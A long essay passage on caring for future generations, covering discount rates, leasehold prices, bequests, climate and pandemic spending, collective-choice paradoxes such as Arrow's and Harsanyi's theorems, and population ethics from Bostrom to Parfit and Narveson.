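Small differences in the discount rate, r, matter a great deal over long periods. At 1.4 per cent a year, a benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth 1,000,000 / 1.014²⁰⁰, or about $62,000, today. At 4.5 per cent, it is worth about $150. The first column below shows the numbers that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate change. The second shows one way to reach 4.5 per cent, with values of d and m that William Nordhaus, a critic of the review, has used.

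| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference d | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity m | 1 | 2 |
| Growth g | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Value today of $1 million in 200 years | $62,000 | $150 |
| Weight on the same wellbeing in 200 years | 82% | 5% |

The last row, which uses d alone, matters most for life experience. Someone who wanted the greatest total could accept the term m g, because an extra dollar improves a poor person's year more than a rich person's. She could also accept Stern's d of 0.1 per cent, which he justified by the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefit. A d of 1.5 per cent is much harder to defend this way, because it would imply a 95 per cent chance of extinction within 200 years.

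Economists disagree about these numbers, but less than the Stern and Nordhaus debate suggests. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the long-term discount rate for risk-free benefits. The median recommendation was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Most did not simply apply Ramsey's formula. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues later surveyed philosophers as well, and argue that economists and philosophers can agree on climate action without settling every question about justice between generations.

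The British government discounts future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year for most projects. That rate is made up of 0.5 points for people's preference for having benefits sooner, 1 point for the risk of catastrophe and 2 points for expected growth in incomes. For health it leaves out the growth part and uses 1.5 per cent, because a year of healthy life does not lose value as people get richer. A healthy year 30 years from now therefore counts for about 64 per cent of one today.

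*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends discounting future benefits by 3 per cent a year for the first 30 years and at lower rates after that. It recommends starting at 1.5 per cent for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which do the most good when society is in trouble. At these rates, £1 million of benefits a century away is worth about £78,000 today for an ordinary project and £339,000 for one that protects against disaster.

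The discount rate can also change with an election. The United States lowered its central rate from 3 to 2 per cent in 2023 (*Circular A-4*, 2025), but withdrew the new guidance in January 2025 (Cordes, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026). The Cato Institute notes that the official estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide fell to $7 or less in President Trump's first term and rose to $190 under President Biden, largely because of discount rates. The lower estimate also left out most of the damage abroad.

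None of these rates measures how much a society gives up for later generations, because a government could use a rate of zero and still invest very little. Freeman and Groom point out that Britain sets public budgets before it chooses projects, so a lower discount rate moves money towards long-lasting projects without increasing total spending.

### Paying for the year 2150

Property prices show more directly how much people will pay for distant benefits. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own a home permanently, as a freehold, while others buy a lease that may last 99 or 999 years. A freehold is worth more than a 100-year lease on the same home only because the freehold continues after the lease runs out, when nearly every buyer will be dead.

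In 2015 the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found that homes with 100-year leases in the UK and Singapore sold for at least 10 per cent less than otherwise identical freeholds, which implies that buyers discounted benefits a century away at less than 2.6 per cent a year.

The discount rate must be low. If rents grow steadily and buyers discount them at a rate 2 percentage points above that growth, the rents after the first 100 years make up about 14 per cent (1/1.02¹⁰⁰) of a freehold's value. If the gap were 4 points, they would make up only 2 per cent, and hardly anyone would pay noticeably more for a freehold than for a 100-year lease.

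This is strong evidence that people can take the distant future into account when they spend large sums, but weaker evidence that they care about the people who will live then. A buyer who expects to move in ten years wants a home that will sell for a good price, and the next buyer will want the same, so the price can reflect rents in 2150 even if every owner is selfish.

Bequests are better evidence of concern. People often die with savings they could have spent, and many use wills or trusts to choose who receives them. Some of this money is left by accident, because people don't know how long they will live or whether they will need expensive care. In 2007, Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton tried to separate intended from accidental bequests, using data on older single Americans. They estimated that about three-quarters had some desire to leave money, and that this desire accounted for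 roughly half of what the group would leave.

This is a much larger sacrifice than 50 cents in an experiment, but most of the money goes to children and other relatives the giver already knows. The money may reach people born centuries later if each generation does the same for its own children, as in Barro and Becker's model of the family line. People without wealthy ancestors gain little from such giving.

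### Climate promises and pandemic budgets

Governments have promised to protect later generations from dangerous climate change, but their policies fall short. In its 2025 report on the emissions gap, the UN Environment Programme put greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes, 2.3 per cent more than the year before. Limiting warming to 2°C would require cutting emissions to about 35 per cent below their 2019 level by 2035. If every country carried out its pledges, the cut would be about 15 per cent. The programme projected that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century under the pledges and by 2.8°C under existing policies.

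In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could halve emissions by 2030 compared with 2019. If a tonne does $190 of damage, as the Biden administration estimated, the world is passing up measures that would bring large gains to later people at a lower cost to people now. The $190 estimate uses a discount rate of about 2 per cent. A much higher rate would reduce the estimate, but a maximiser of life experience would have no reason to choose one.

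Pandemic preparedness is also underfunded. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost $31.1 billion a year, including $10.5 billion a year in new international funding. The Pandemic Fund, set up by governments that year to help fill the gap, began with about $2 billion in total. The International Monetary Fund had estimated the economic losses from Covid-19 at $13.8 trillion up to 2024, more than 440 times the annual cost of preparation.

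But the next pandemic may well come while today's voters are alive, so underfunding protection against it looks more like poor planning than a lack of concern for the unborn. Poor planning may also explain some of the delay on climate change. In addition, a country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so even a government that cared deeply about later generations might wait for others to act.

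### Why people promise more than they pay

People express a good deal of concern when researchers ask them directly. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

Questions about lives are more revealing, because lives, unlike dollars, do not matter less to richer people. In 1994 Maureen Cropper and colleagues reported a survey of about 3,000 American households. The median respondent judged saving one life today as good as saving six lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. The 100-year answer implies a discount rate on lives of nearly 4 per cent a year.

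Shane Frederick showed in 2003 that answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. Cropper's respondents had chosen between programmes, and some may have doubted that the later one would work or expected better technology to save future people anyway. With other wordings, Frederick found little or no preference for present lives. The answers are too unstable to give a precise discount rate for future lives, though people who treated all lives equally would probably not be so easily swayed.

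People may also exaggerate their concern because others think well of those who help later generations, as the title of one 2023 study indicates, *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations regardless of the cost for current others*. Survey respondents can earn that approval, or at least their own, without giving anything up. Support falls when the cost is more concrete. Kuo and colleagues report that 45 per cent of Taiwanese people in 2021 were unwilling to pay higher fuel taxes to protect the environment. Of those willing, fewer than one in five would accept an increase of more than 6 per cent. Yet 87 per cent supported government subsidies for electric scooters.

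Distrust of government could also explain why people who care about later generations oppose such taxes. Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, and reported in 2021 that those with more trust in their political institutions were more supportive of costly policies on climate change and public debt. The most popular carbon tax in Kuo's survey returned the money through lower sales taxes and direct payments. People who distrust the government may have preferred this tax because the government would keep less of the money, but it may also have appealed to people who just wanted to pay less.

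People also underestimate how willing others are to give. Respondents to Andre's survey guessed on average that 43 per cent of people in their country would give 1 per cent of their income, but 69 per cent said they would. This resembles Hauser's experiment, in which many more people limited what they took once they knew that everyone else would have to.

Uncertainty about the distant future seems less important. Nobody knows what a flat in London will be worth in 2150, but buyers pay for it because they own the benefit and can sell it. Uncertainty probably does more harm when people who would rather not pay use it as an excuse to wait.

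Distrust of governments and other people best explains why people do not make even the modest sacrifices they say they support, but it cannot explain why those sacrifices are modest. Someone who valued a stranger's life in 2226 as much as her own would probably offer far more than 1 per cent of her income if she thought it would help. In the 2024 survey *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, participants gave less to generations that were socially more distant from them, and those who gave more to future people also supported climate policies more strongly. Low concern for future people therefore seems to limit how much people would give even if they trusted everyone involved.

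### Caring through attachment

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the things people already love give them reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish. He thinks it is a mistake to measure people's concern for the future only by how much they want to benefit future people.

Scheffler had earlier asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that everyone else would die 30 days after their own death. He expected that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher might see little point in starting on a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop, and a composer might wonder who would listen. If so, the value of what people do now depends partly on people they will never meet.

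Scheffler uses examples like these to develop four kinds of reason to care about later generations. People love humanity and would be sad to see it end. They have an interest in living lives that feel worthwhile, which may require humanity to have a future. They value things such as music, science and friendship, and valuing something partly means wanting it to last. They also have a reason to do something for later people in return, because their own activities depend on those people existing. All four reasons begin with attachments people have now. Scheffler calls this a conservative disposition, though not in the political sense.

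This view fits much of the evidence. People leave money to their children, make larger sacrifices for future members of their own group, and respond to reminders of those who will come later. But people are more attached to some groups than to others, so someone who loves her village and its language has strong reasons to protect its future, and perhaps weak ones to protect people on another continent.

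The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that some of these reasons are the wrong sort. If protecting humanity matters because it makes my work feel worthwhile, I seem to be treating the happiness of huge numbers of people as a means to my own satisfaction. She also doubts that what people already care about shows what they ought to care about. Scheffler can reply that he does not reject duties to benefit others, and that people are more likely to act on reasons connected to their own lives.

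Greaves's objection is about what people should care about. Scheffler's account still seems to describe what they do care about better than the idea that they want the greatest total of life experience. Someone who loves music wants there to be listeners in 500 years, but she may not mind much whether there are two billion or ten billion.

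## Can many people, or many generations, act as one maximiser?

Climate policies and pandemic budgets result from the choices of many people who disagree, so they may not reveal a single set of priorities. Even if every person had a utility function, humanity might not have one, because a group's choices also depend on how it combines its members' preferences.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

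Suppose a town with three voters owns a forest. The town can sell the timber and spend the money now, save the forest for the voters' children, or save it for their grandchildren.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | spend now | children | grandchildren |
| Ben | children | grandchildren | spend now |
| Carla | grandchildren | spend now | children |

Carla expects the children to waste the money, so if the grandchildren can't have the forest, she would rather spend it herself.

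Amy, Ben and Carla each rank the town's options consistently, but their majority votes produce an inconsistent ranking. Amy and Carla outvote Ben to put spending above saving for the children. Amy and Ben outvote Carla to put saving for the children above saving for the grandchildren. Ben and Carla outvote Amy to put saving for the grandchildren above spending. A utility function for the town would need u(spend) > u(children) > u(grandchildren) > u(spend), which is impossible. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

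The town can still reach a decision, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If it first compares spending with saving for the children, spending wins and then loses to saving for the grandchildren. If it first compares saving for the children with saving for the grandchildren, the children's savings win and then lose to spending. An outsider who saw only the final decision would learn more about who chose the order than about what the town wants.

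The cycle depends on Carla's unusual ranking. If she ranked saving for the children second, it would beat both other options. Majority votes are consistent whenever the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If patience worked like this, the favourite option of the voter with middling patience would always win.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that it does not once people vote on plans lasting several years. In their example, three voters get the same utility from consumption and differ only in their yearly discount factor, the number by which they multiply the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Someone with a factor of 0 cares only about this year, and someone with a factor of 1 cares equally about every year. With numbers filled in, the plans look like this:

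| Plan | Consumption in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Late beats Steady by two votes to one, Early beats Late, and Steady beats Early. Jackson and Yariv prove that in any such group of three or more, some set of plans will produce a cycle unless a majority have the same discount factor. The cycles disappear if every pair of plans on offer differs only by moving consumption in one direction, earlier or later, but real budgets rarely meet that condition.

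### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine preferences. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the group while meeting four conditions:

1. The rule works for any consistent rankings that the members might have.
2. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
3. No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts whatever the others want.
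4. How the group ranks X against Y depends only on how its members rank X against Y, and not on what they think of Z.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* calls the fourth condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.

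A points system shows what the fourth condition excludes. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. Three rank spending first, the children second and the grandchildren last. The other two rank the children first, the grandchildren second and spending last. The children win with 7 points to spending's 6. If those two move the grandchildren to last place, spending gets 8 points and wins, although no voter has changed how she ranks spending against the children.

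Arrow's theorem rules out a method of combining preferences that can be relied on whatever people want, but it does not imply that every group is incoherent. A group whose members mostly agree may never have cyclic preferences, and a dictatorship has a utility function if the dictator does. The theorem also applies only to methods that use people's rankings and ignore how strongly they feel.

### Harsanyi's theorem

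The main result on the other side uses strength of preference. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. It follows that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

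W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

To see why, suppose a prize can go to Amy or Ben, and each gets a utility of 1 from winning it and 0 from losing it. The group values Amy winning at 3 and Ben winning at 2. As an expected-utility maximiser, it must value a coin toss for the prize at 2.5. Suppose they could share the prize instead, and each values sharing at 0.5. Amy and Ben are both indifferent between sharing and the coin toss, so the group must be too. It therefore values sharing at 2.5, which is the weighted sum of their utilities, 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5.

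A sum like this would settle the town's dispute over the forest. Suppose the voters have these utilities, which fit their rankings:

| Option | Amy | Ben | Carla | Equal weights | Amy counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Children | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grandchildren | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Each column of totals gives a consistent ranking, but the two rankings are opposites. The theorem does not determine which weights to use, and people's choices cannot reveal them, because choices do not put different people's utilities on a common scale. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes a related worry, that the utility numbers represent preferences and may not measure wellbeing. The philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Amartya Sen thought the theorem had little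 relevance to social ethics.

A bigger difficulty for the claim that humanity is a maximiser is that Harsanyi assumed the group was coherent. His theorem shows what a coherent group would maximise, not that any group is coherent. A fair-minded group might also not want to be coherent. If it cares equally about Amy and Ben, expected utility requires it to be indifferent between giving Amy a prize and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

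The unanimity condition is also harder to defend when people disagree about the facts. Two men might both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves, for a broad class of preferences, that if no estimate of the probabilities is acceptable to everyone, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must ignore somebody altogether. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this by weakening the condition so that agreements like the duel need not count. Society's utilities are then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs.

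*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group which nearly respects unanimity will nearly maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But even a group that met every condition exactly would maximise whatever its members care about. If most of them preferred small families to more descendants, the group would too.

### A patient person and an impatient one

Suppose two people share their income and choose whichever option has the higher average value to them. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. They can have 10 units of utility each now or 14 each in a year. Their discount factors average 0.7, so waiting is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 on average, and they take the 10 now.

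If the same choice is a year away, the 10 units are worth 10 × 0.7 = 7.0. The 14 units are two years away, so the impatient person multiplies them by 0.5² = 0.25 and the patient one by 0.9² = 0.81. The average is 0.53, so the 14 units are worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42. The pair therefore plans to wait for the 14 units, but abandons the plan when the year is up.

Neither person has present bias, though the pair's choices resemble those of someone who keeps putting off tedious work. The impatient one always wants the 10 and the patient one always wants the 14. The pair's plans change because the impatient person hardly cares about the distant future, so the patient person's wishes decide the plans for it. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). Everyone in this population is consistent, although psychologists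 and economists often use the same formula to describe individuals who are not.

The pair could become consistent by agreeing on a compromise factor of 0.7 and sticking to it, but they would then sometimes have to reject plans they both want. Suppose a new plan would give each of them 24 more units now, 70 fewer next year and 50 more the year after. It is worth 24 − 35 + 12.5 = 1.5 to the impatient person and 24 − 63 + 40.5 = 1.5 to the patient one, so both want it. At the compromise factor it is worth 24 − 49 + 24.5 = −0.5, so they would have to turn it down.

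*Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of Jackson and Yariv's paper, proves that every compromise has this problem. If people's discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and is consistent over time must use one person's discount factor and ignore everyone who has a different one. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) sets a weaker condition, that the group respect unanimity only about single payments on given dates, and shows that the geometric mean of people's discount factors is then consistent. For this pair the mean is about 0.67, and if they used it they would still reject the plan they both want.

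Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Each of 60 participants made 38 choices that affected other participants' pay but not their own. To avoid real delays, the researchers assigned each member of a group a discount factor and used it to work out what later payments were worth to that member.

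In one choice, 105 units now was worth a total of 290 to a group of three, and 160 units a period later was worth 256. When both payments were delayed by another period, the totals were 196 and 216. Someone who maximised the total would therefore choose the earlier payment in the first case and the later one in the second. Over several such pairs, three-quarters of participants showed a present bias and only one chose consistently. About a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality. Adding up the payoffs is enough to produce this bias, so the participants need not have been confused or impatient.

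Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the experiment's participants were never asked to reconsider a plan later, so the experiment could not show anyone abandoning one. They also point out that the theorem assumes each person's influence stays the same. A group can be consistent if each member's weight is multiplied by her discount factor every year. After one year, the pair's weights would be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, or 36 and 64 per cent. Waiting for the 14 units would then be worth 14 × 0.757 = 10.6, and the pair would keep to its plan. After ten years, the impatient person would have less than 0.3 per cent of the influence.

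This seems right in an example from Millner and Heal, even though it may sound unfair. Identical twins inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. By 70 the impatient twin has spent most of her share. A planner who still gave the twins equal weight would divide what was left equally again, taking money from the frugal twin. Most people would say that the impatient twin has already had her share. A consistent group therefore has to remember what it has done, or at least when it started. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, where the best strategy for maximising total welfare depends on how much time has passed.

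This solution suits couples and business partners better than nations. Millner and Heal imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, where some citizens want to use it quickly and others want to save it. New impatient citizens keep being born, and they have not had their turn. If each generation divides influence among its members as the last one did, the country will keep revising its plans.

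### Generations that each favour themselves

Plans can unravel even if everyone alive agrees. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, modelled a series of generations that each control their own saving and nothing else. Generation t wants to maximise

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …],

where cₜ is its consumption, δ is the discount factor from one generation to the next, and β is an extra factor below 1 on everyone who comes later. If β were 1, each generation would carry out its parents' plans, as in a family line whose members all care about their children's utility. With a lower β, parents favour themselves over their children but do not favour their children over their grandchildren to the same degree. They want their children to save more than the children will choose to.

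For example, let δ be 2/3, β be 1/2 and u be the natural logarithm of consumption. The first generation has 100 units of wealth, and whatever a generation saves doubles before the next one receives it. With logarithmic utility, it is best to divide wealth in proportion to the weights:

1. A generation gives itself a weight of 1. Its successors have weights of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on, which also add up to 1. It therefore consumes half its wealth and saves half.
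2. It would like its children to divide their wealth differently. It gives them a weight of 1/3 and everyone after them a total of 2/3, so it wants them to save two-thirds.
3. When the children are in charge, they give themselves a weight of 1 and save half, just as their parents did.

Saving half is an equilibrium, meaning that no generation can do better by its own standards, given what the others will do. Wealth stays at 100, and every generation consumes 50. The table compares this with other possibilities. For each one, the last column shows the constant level of consumption across all generations that the first generation would find equally good.

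| Share saved | Consumption of the first four generations | Equally good constant level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves 50% | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50.0 |
| Everyone saves 60% | 40, 48, 57.6, 69.1 | 52.6 |
| Only the first saves 60% | 40, 60, 60, 60 | 49.0 |
| The first saves 50%, the rest 60% | 50, 40, 48, 57.6 | 53.7 |

Every generation would be better off by its own standards if all of them saved 60 per cent. The second generation would consume 48 instead of 50 but would still prefer this rule, because its descendants gain so much. But the first generation loses if it alone saves 60 per cent, and it does best if it saves 50 per cent while its successors save 60. Each later generation has the same incentive to save less, so a promise to save more would not last unless something enforced it.

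To an outsider, these generations would look like a single consistent agent, because someone with a discount factor of 1/2 and no extra β would also save half her wealth for ever. Their saving therefore fits a utility function that none of them has. Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) makes the general point that a society can save as if it discounted the future at a constant rate even though no generation does so. The outsider could tell the two cases apart by offering to bind everyone to saving 60 per cent, which the generations would accept and the single agent would refuse.

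Arrow did not think that a β below 1 was a moral failing. He calculated that in a simple model, treating all generations equally could require people to save two-thirds of their income, which he thought was too much to ask. People can recognise a duty to their successors without sacrificing everything to it. The bias can also go the other way when generations overlap. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) describe a model in which β is above 1, and today's society expects that tomorrow's will save too much and give too little to the old.

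### Binding one's successors

Constitutions, trusts and endowments can supply some of the missing enforcement by limiting how much people can spend when they would be tempted to spend more. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. A university endowment works similarly when a donor's terms allow the trustees to spend only a few per cent a year.

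A rule gives less protection if the people it binds can change it. Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009, then loosened it in 2025 to pay for defence and infrastructure, with the required two-thirds majority. Requiring a large majority helps when some living people want to keep the rule, as in Millner and Heal's divided oil nation. It would not help in Phelps and Pollak's model, where every member of a generation agrees to break the rule when the time comes. Political rivalry is another problem, because a government that expects to lose power has a reason to spend money before its opponents can.

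A rule that nobody can change is risky because the people who write it cannot foresee wars or new technologies, and they may exempt themselves. In the example, the first generation would most like to save 50 per cent and bind all its successors to saving 67 per cent. Its children would then consume only 33 units. The children would still prefer this to having no rule, but they would do much better if everyone, including their parents, saved 60 per cent.

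Respect for earlier generations can make a rule last without force. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, note that people who inherit a clean planet or the family silver often feel bound to pass it on because their ancestors would have wanted them to. Each generation would have more reason to save if it could count on its successors to respect its wishes. They argue that such a commitment can benefit the people it binds as well as their ancestors.

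These institutions make a society more like a single agent, but only in the decisions they cover. A fund with a fixed spending rule follows the same plan for decades, so its choices may well fit a utility function. The citizens can still disagree as much as before, and their majority preferences about schools or roads may still be cyclic. The rule also reflects what its founders could agree on, which need not maximise total life experience or anything else.

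Humanity as a whole has no such institution. Players in the shared-pool experiment could not opt out of a binding vote, but a country can leave a treaty, as the United States has done twice with the Paris climate agreement.

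## Would more lives be better, and do people think so?

A couple who stop at one child, or a country that leaves a climate treaty, may be failing to do what is best, or may value other things more than the greatest amount of life. To decide between these descriptions, we need to know whether a world with more people is better. This question belongs to population ethics, and Derek Parfit posed most of the field's problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

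Total utilitarianism is the most direct argument that more lives are better. It ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives, so if N people have an average wellbeing of Q, the value of the outcome is N × Q. In an example from *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, 100 people at a wellbeing of 10 are as good as 200 people at 5. Having a happy child therefore makes the world better even if nobody else benefits. But people should not necessarily have as many children as possible, because crowding might lower Q faster than N rises. Total wellbeing resembles life experience, but wellbeing can also include things other than experience, such as having real friends instead of the simulated ones in an experience machine.

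### Ten trillion lives a second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) supposes that each could support 10 billion people, so 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each lived for about a century, every century of delay in settling these stars would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than 10 trillion fewer a second. Counting simulated people living on computers would raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

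Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed to a total utilitarian, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to delay settling them by more than a few decades. If settlement would last a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years of settlement on average.

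On the same figures, birth rates hardly matter in themselves. If the world had 5 billion people instead of 10 billion for the next thousand years, and each lived to 80, about 60 billion fewer people would live. By Bostrom's lower estimate, delaying space colonisation by less than a hundredth of a second would lose as many lives. A total utilitarian who accepted that estimate would worry about falling fertility mainly because a smaller population might be more likely to die out, as Spears and Geruso have argued.

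The argument assumes that settling the stars is possible, that most lives there would be worth living, and that we should count people who will never exist if we fail. Bostrom also considers what follows if we count only people alive now and those who will exist in any case. Extinction would then have deprived the six billion people alive in 2003 of about 40 years each, on average. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease. Someone who holds this view might prefer speed to safety, if faster progress gave people alive today a chance of living to enjoy the results.

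### Two trillion lives barely worth living

Parfit's best-known objection to the total view compares two populations. In the first, 10 billion people have excellent lives at a wellbeing of 100. In the second, 2 trillion people have lives at a wellbeing of 1, which are only just worth living. The totals are 1 trillion and 2 trillion, so on the total view the second population is twice as good. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It still follows if wellbeing in the second population is only 0.1, because 20 trillion people at that level would also have a total of 2 trillion.

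Some philosophers accept the conclusion and doubt the intuition against it. *Population Ethics* points out that people are bad at imagining trillions of anything, and that they may picture a life barely worth living as bad, though by definition it is good for the person living it. They may also imagine themselves in each world and choose the one where they would be happier.

Parfit also found an argument for the conclusion that doesn't start from the total view. It begins with 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 100 and adds another 10 billion at 50. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people are glad to be alive and the first group is unaffected. Moving everyone to 80 then seems to be an improvement, since it raises the average from 75 and removes the inequality. It follows that 20 billion people at 80 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating these steps leads to an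 enormous population with lives barely worth living.

In the forum post *The Mere Cable Channel Addition Paradox* (2012), a writer called Ghatanathoah compares this argument to adding television channels. Someone who gets extra channels free is no worse off, even if the channels are not very good, but that doesn't mean she should spend her food money on as many channels as possible. In Parfit's first step, the new people likewise arrive with everything they need to live at 50. On a real planet, they would need food and land that could have made other people's lives better.

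The analogy is a good argument against the idea that a crowded world is the best use of limited resources. It does less to show that Parfit's larger population is worse than his smaller one, because he was comparing the two worlds regardless of how they came about. Channels also matter only to the people who watch them, whereas a new person's life matters to that person. The analogy will not convince someone who thinks this is a reason to create her.

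### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

The average view ranks populations by Q alone, so 10 billion people at 100 are better than 2 trillion at 1. It has very little support among moral philosophers, because it has strange results of its own:

- One person at 101 is better than 10 billion people at 100.
- If ten people are in agony at −100, adding a million more at −99 makes the world better, because it raises the average.
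- If 100 people are at 100, it is better to add one person in agony at −100 than ten people with good lives at 50. The first addition lowers the average to about 98 and the second to about 95.

Another approach is to count a life as an improvement only if its quality exceeds some critical level above zero. The value of a population is then N × (Q − α), where α is the critical level, set to 10 in the table.

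| View | 10 billion people at 100 | 2 trillion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level of 10 | 900 billion | −18 trillion |

This also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that adding people with mildly good lives makes things worse. Adding ten people at 3 changes the total by 10 × (3 − 10) = −70, while adding one miserable person at −50 changes it by only −60. So on this view, it would be better to create the miserable person than the ten people with mildly good lives.

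Philosophers have proved that every theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must give up another principle that seems highly plausible. Budolfson and Spears, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that this matters less than it appears to for theories of value and for policy. Governments never have to choose between Parfit's two worlds, so how a theory ranks those worlds may have little bearing on whether governments should help parents with childcare.

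### Making people happy or making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". We can benefit someone who exists by curing her illness, but if we never create a person, nobody misses out. This would explain why few people feel sorry for the children a childless couple might have had.

Many philosophers combine this neutrality with a judgement about bad lives. A couple seem to have a strong reason not to have a child they know would live in constant agony, but no moral reason, or only a weak one, to have a child they know would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of claims the Asymmetry. It is hard to justify, because a child who never exists neither benefits from avoiding a bad life nor loses a good one.

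In *Population and Having Children Now*, written after he gave up utilitarianism, Narveson still denies that parents benefit a child by creating it, but he says that people leading good lives are normally a good thing, partly because they are useful and pleasant to others. He thinks people are free to have children or not, provided they can afford them and do not seriously burden others. On this view, another happy child can make the world better, but no one has a duty to have one.

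Neutrality is harder to defend as a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose Tom already exists, and Ada might:

| Outcome | Tom's wellbeing | Ada's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | never exists |
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 |

If creating someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, outcomes 2 and 3 each seem as good as outcome 1, so they must be as good as each other. But outcome 3 is clearly better than outcome 2, because it is much better for Ada and no worse for Tom. The philosopher John Broome used cases like this to argue against neutrality.

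A defender can reply that the outcomes with Ada cannot be ranked against the one without her, even as equals, just as the two careers that differed in love and money could not be ranked against each other. Outcome 3 can then be better than outcome 2 while neither is better or worse than outcome 1. This reply gives up completeness, and it leads to another of Broome's objections. Suppose that in a fourth outcome Tom is at 45 and Ada at 80. This is better than outcome 2, since Ada gains 50 and Tom loses only 5. If outcome 1 were better than the fourth outcome, it would also be better than outcome 2, which neutrality rules out. So the fourth outcome cannot be worse than outcome 1, even though Tom is worse off in it and adding Ada was supposed to be neutral.

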